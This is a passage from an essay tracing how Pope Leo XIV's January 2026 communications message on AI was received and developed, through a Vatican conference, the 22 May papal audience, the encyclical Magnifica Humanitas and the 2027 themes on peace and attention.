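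Of the nine morning speakers she describes, only Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter for The New York Times, spoke mainly about relationships with chatbots. Hill said that in her reporting she had come across many people who lost touch with reality through such relationships. She added that everyone who uses these systems has difficulty knowing what is true. Her warning was broader than Leo's, since he had worried most about vulnerable people on this point.

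Eli Pariser, who popularized the term "filter bubble" and now runs a non-profit that builds digital public spaces, said that AI "can be engineered to be parasitic or pro-social". Leo makes a similar point in the Italian text of the message, where he writes of chatbots that someone has *made* too affectionate. If a company can design a chatbot to keep users attached to it, it can also design one that encourages them to return to their friends. Pariser wanted a positive vision of social life alongside powerful AI, and thought that politicians of different parties and religious institutions could agree on one. In the message, Leo writes much more about what to prevent than about what such a life would look like.

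Two speakers from outside Europe and the United States developed the message's short passage on bias. Paola Ricaurte Quijano, a professor at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, described a chatbot that could not write in Mixe, an indigenous language with more than 100,000 speakers. Leo had complained that the data behind AI represent society inadequately. Her example gives his title a meaning that few journalists had noticed in January, because it shows that a system can fail to preserve a human voice by never having learned the language, even if it imitates no one.

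Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, argued that inequality in who can shape AI matters more than inequality in who has access to it. He warned against leaving the future of communication to "a handful of companies, countries and world views". The words "handful of companies" are Leo's, but Rosman added countries and world views. Including countries changes the remedy, because stricter rules for American firms would not by themselves give African researchers a say. Rosman is trying to give them one by building grassroots groups across the continent.

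Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, spoke for people she calls the "excoded". They include artists whose work AI companies have taken, people whom identification systems mistake for someone else, and people killed after military systems used AI to choose targets. Leo had discussed the artists in January but had not mentioned war, which became one of the encyclical's main subjects four days after she spoke.

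Vineet Khosla, the chief technology officer of The Washington Post, made the contribution that is hardest to reconcile with the message. He said that a generation of users already asks AI for news, and that the newspaper wants to reach them there with reliable information and use tools that take over some of its reporters' tasks. Leo accepts AI as a help with communication, so he has no obvious objection to the tools. But he fears that people will treat AI as an oracle and stop checking sources, and a newspaper that answers through a chatbot could encourage that habit even when its answers are right.

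Marijana Grbeša Zenzerović, a professor at the University of Zagreb who advises the Council of Europe on online safety, supported the message most directly. She said that people no longer trust anyone or anything, and that Leo's three pillars are the only solution. Each pillar is a single word broad enough to cover almost any sensible policy, so she expects a lot from them.

The afternoon was supposed to make the pillars practical. In her Vatican News report, which a Vietnamese site republished as Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Think, collaborate, learn* (2026), Linda Bordoni attributes much of the discussion to the speakers collectively. They wanted an alliance among technology companies, policymakers, theologians and civil society, and an education that includes empathy and spiritual discernment as well as technical skill. Few of the proposals she reports are more specific than Leo's own.

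One speaker, Daniel Dzuban of Sony Electronics, did represent a group with a practical project. He was acting chair of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from and how it was edited. (Bordoni calls it the Coalition for Content "Providence".) Such a record could help media companies clearly mark AI-generated content, as Leo asked them to in January. Bordoni quotes Dzuban only on the general need for accountability at every stage of development.

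Bishop Paul Tighe, the secretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, summed up the day in one word, "agency". His main conclusion was that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He described responsibility as the duty of engineers, entrepreneurs and consumers to decide "when to AI and when not to AI". This reading, like Father Dailey's column, makes the message useful to someone with no power over the industry. Unlike Dailey, Tighe includes engineers and entrepreneurs, but he asks when to use AI, whereas Leo had also asked its builders to change how they design it and make money from it.

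### What Leo added on 22 May

The next morning the participants met the Pope. Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with participants in the International Conference*, refers to the January message three times. He links it to the encyclical due within days, repeating that the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological" and hoping that the encyclical "will contribute to answering this challenge".

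Leo's language about chatbots had become firmer. In January he wrote that technology that exploits the need for relationships *can* have painful consequences and damage society. In May he spoke of "the damage caused when chatbots and other technologies exploit our need for human relationships" as something that had already happened. He cited this damage and the unbridled promotion of technology at the expense of human dignity as evidence of "an eclipse of the sense of what it means to be human". The Vatican's text cites the January message here, but that message doesn't contain the word "eclipse". The phrase recalls a 1995 encyclical in which John Paul II wrote of an eclipse of the sense of God and of man.

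Most of what Leo added was religious. He reminded his audience that the Church takes an interest in the media because the Church exists to bring people to salvation. He said that people can understand the truth about humanity only by contemplating Christ, and that truly preserving someone's face and voice "must necessarily entail an encounter" with Christ. In January, literacy had meant checking sources, protecting personal data and understanding how feeds and the AI economy work, but in May Leo said that it must also include "an education in the truth about God and about humanity".

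A non-believer can accept most of the January message by skipping its first few paragraphs, as Cercas and PC Gamer did. The May address is much harder to read that way. It would also be harder to turn into public policy, because a state school could teach children to check a chatbot's answers but could hardly adopt the rest of Leo's syllabus. He was speaking to guests of the Vatican, and may have wanted to tell them what he had left implicit for a wider readership.

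Leo again worried about the young, this time about AI's effect on children's spiritual, physical and intellectual development. He quoted the instruction to the young in the Second Vatican Council's decree on the media to "learn moderation and discipline". As in March, the advice concerns families and schools. Parents and teachers should guide the young, and the address contains no appeal to legislators or companies. Leo ended by hoping for "a restored trust in technology" as a fruit of human genius, a warmer phrase than any in the message.

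*An Eclipse of What It Means to Be Human*, published in Letters from Leo, an American newsletter about the Pope, treated the address as a preview of the encyclical. It called the "anthropological" sentence the likely thesis of the coming document and presented it as something Leo had told the conference that Friday, although he was quoting his own earlier words when he said it.

### How the encyclical changed the message's place

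Leo released the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, counts five chapters and 245 numbered points. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) puts its length at 43,000 words, about twenty times that of the January message. An encyclical also carries far more authority. After that, anyone who wanted Leo's considered teaching on AI would go to the encyclical first and read the message as an earlier, shorter treatment of some of the same subjects. OSV News had called the message "programmatic" in January, which was partly a prediction, and it proved correct.

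Axios's summary of the encyclical allows a rough comparison with what Leo had said before:

| Subject | January message | Address of 22 May | *Magnifica Humanitas*, according to Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment to chatbots | "Affectionate" chatbots can occupy a person's intimate life | Chatbots have done damage by exploiting the need for relationships | Vulnerable users can mistake simulated care for real connection |
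| Corporate power | A few companies can influence behaviour and rewrite history | Not mentioned | A few actors hold the data, the computing power and the influence over regulation |
| Neutrality | Digital innovation is "ambivalent", and models reflect their builders' worldview | Technology is a fruit of human genius | AI carries the values of those who design, finance, train and deploy it |
| War | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI can speed up lethal decisions and distance people from responsibility for them |

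Leo's view of attachment to chatbots changed least. He still objected to simulated feeling and worried most about vulnerable people. But this was now one of a wider set of concerns. Axios lists five warnings: simulated care, weaker human judgment, inequality, disinformation and war.

Leo had moved further on corporate power. In January he feared what the companies might do to people's minds and memories. According to Axios, the encyclical warns about inequality, including corporate influence over regulation. This is a problem for the January message, which looks to regulation for protection, because legislators may not provide that protection if a few companies can shape the rules.

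The word "neutral" does not appear in the January message, but Cercas and Bishop Pompili both denied that technology is neutral when they discussed Leo's thinking. Leo denied it himself in the encyclical published on 25 May. Calling technology "not neutral" differs in practice from calling it "ambivalent". A tool can be ambivalent because one person uses it well and another badly, but a hiring system that has learned from a firm's past prejudices is not neutral, because it will tend to repeat them even when a fair-minded manager runs it. Leo had already made this argument in the January message's paragraph on bias. In the encyclical he extends it to those who pay for the systems and applies it to decisions about jobs, credit and public services.

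Leo's speech at the presentation had a very different emphasis from his January message. He spoke of autonomous weapons and of algorithms that shut people out of healthcare and work, but did not mention chatbots. He also named a benefit missing from the message, technologies "capable of alleviating immense suffering". He thanked Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and accepted his "invitation to walk together". In January, Leo had called for an alliance between people and their tools, but had complained about a handful of companies whose founders *Time* had celebrated, including Olah's colleague Dario Amodei.

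Press coverage focused on the larger document, the encyclical. LaPresse put the risk of new forms of dehumanisation in its headline, and Axios opened with the Tower of Babel, concentrated power and people reduced to data points. Axios traced the encyclical back to *Rerum Novarum* but did not mention the January message. Vatican News connected the message to the encyclical, and Bordoni cited them together as a sign of how much AI matters to the Pope. PC Gamer's May article also connected them, citing the January message on the danger to creative work. These writers treated the message as a forerunner of the encyclical.

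None of these reports led with chatbots, although CNN, Business Insider and Dexerto had in January. The 43,000-word encyclical gave journalists more topics to choose from. The public may still have been interested in chatbots. Dan Rober, a professor of Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, told Axios that the encyclical's warnings about children, screens and people who use chatbots as therapists or in place of friends could resonate "well beyond Catholic circles".

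Even the Catholic media professionals for whom popes write these annual messages turned their attention to the encyclical. SIGNIS's *Magnifica Humanitas and the Future of Catholic Communication* reports an analysis by Carlos Ferraro, who leads SIGNIS in Latin America and the Caribbean. He considers the encyclical a pastoral, cultural and strategic framework for the association's work from 2026 to 2030.

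The Vatican used the encyclical's vocabulary again on 11 August, when it announced "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace" as the theme of the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2027. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2027* (2026), Leo wants to draw attention to the moral responsibility of people in public service. The subtitle, "Politics as Preventive Responsibility", gives politicians the leading role, which they did not have in his address of 22 May.

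### Attention as the theme for 2027

For the next World Communications Day, Leo chose a subject closer to the January message. On 29 September 2026 the Dicastery for Communication announced the theme, which Catholic Culture's *‘Paying attention in the age of clickbait’* gives in English as "A New Gaze: Paying Attention in the Age of Clickbait". *Papst rät zu "Achtsamkeit im Zeitalter von Clickbaits"*, from the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, gives the date of the event as 9 May 2027. Its German version of the theme uses *Achtsamkeit*, the usual word for mindfulness.

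El Pregonero's *Tema de la Jornada Mundial de las Comunicaciones 2027* (2026) quotes the dicastery's statement at length in Spanish. The statement begins with the attention economy, the competition for a few moments of interest in an endless flow of content. The dicastery says this competition is changing people's mental abilities and making their communication shallower. It blames a lack of real attention, which digital culture feeds, for instant reactions, superficial relationships and a readiness to label and reject others.

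The dicastery's answer is a "conversion" of the gaze, so that people look again at the world, others and themselves as Christ sees them. It derives "attention" from the Latin *ad-tendere*, to stretch towards, much as Leo began the January message with the origins of the words for a person. It describes attention as a form of generosity and says that communicators should neither capture nor sell it. *Pope Leo’s communications day theme highlights risks of the ‘attention economy’* (Glatz, 2026) quotes the dicastery's call to rediscover "a genuinely healthy attention".

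The dicastery's stated reasons concern digital culture in general, so this was probably not the Vatican's reply to the headlines about AI girlfriends. Leo had also made the same complaint before those headlines appeared. The January message criticises the pursuit of "a few extra seconds of attention".

Leo is due to publish the new message in January 2027. In *Despite Promise of Clickbait, Pay Attention to the Person*, a commentary on the Archdiocese of Philadelphia's news site, Gambino (2026) expects the message to direct people's gaze to God and to one another.
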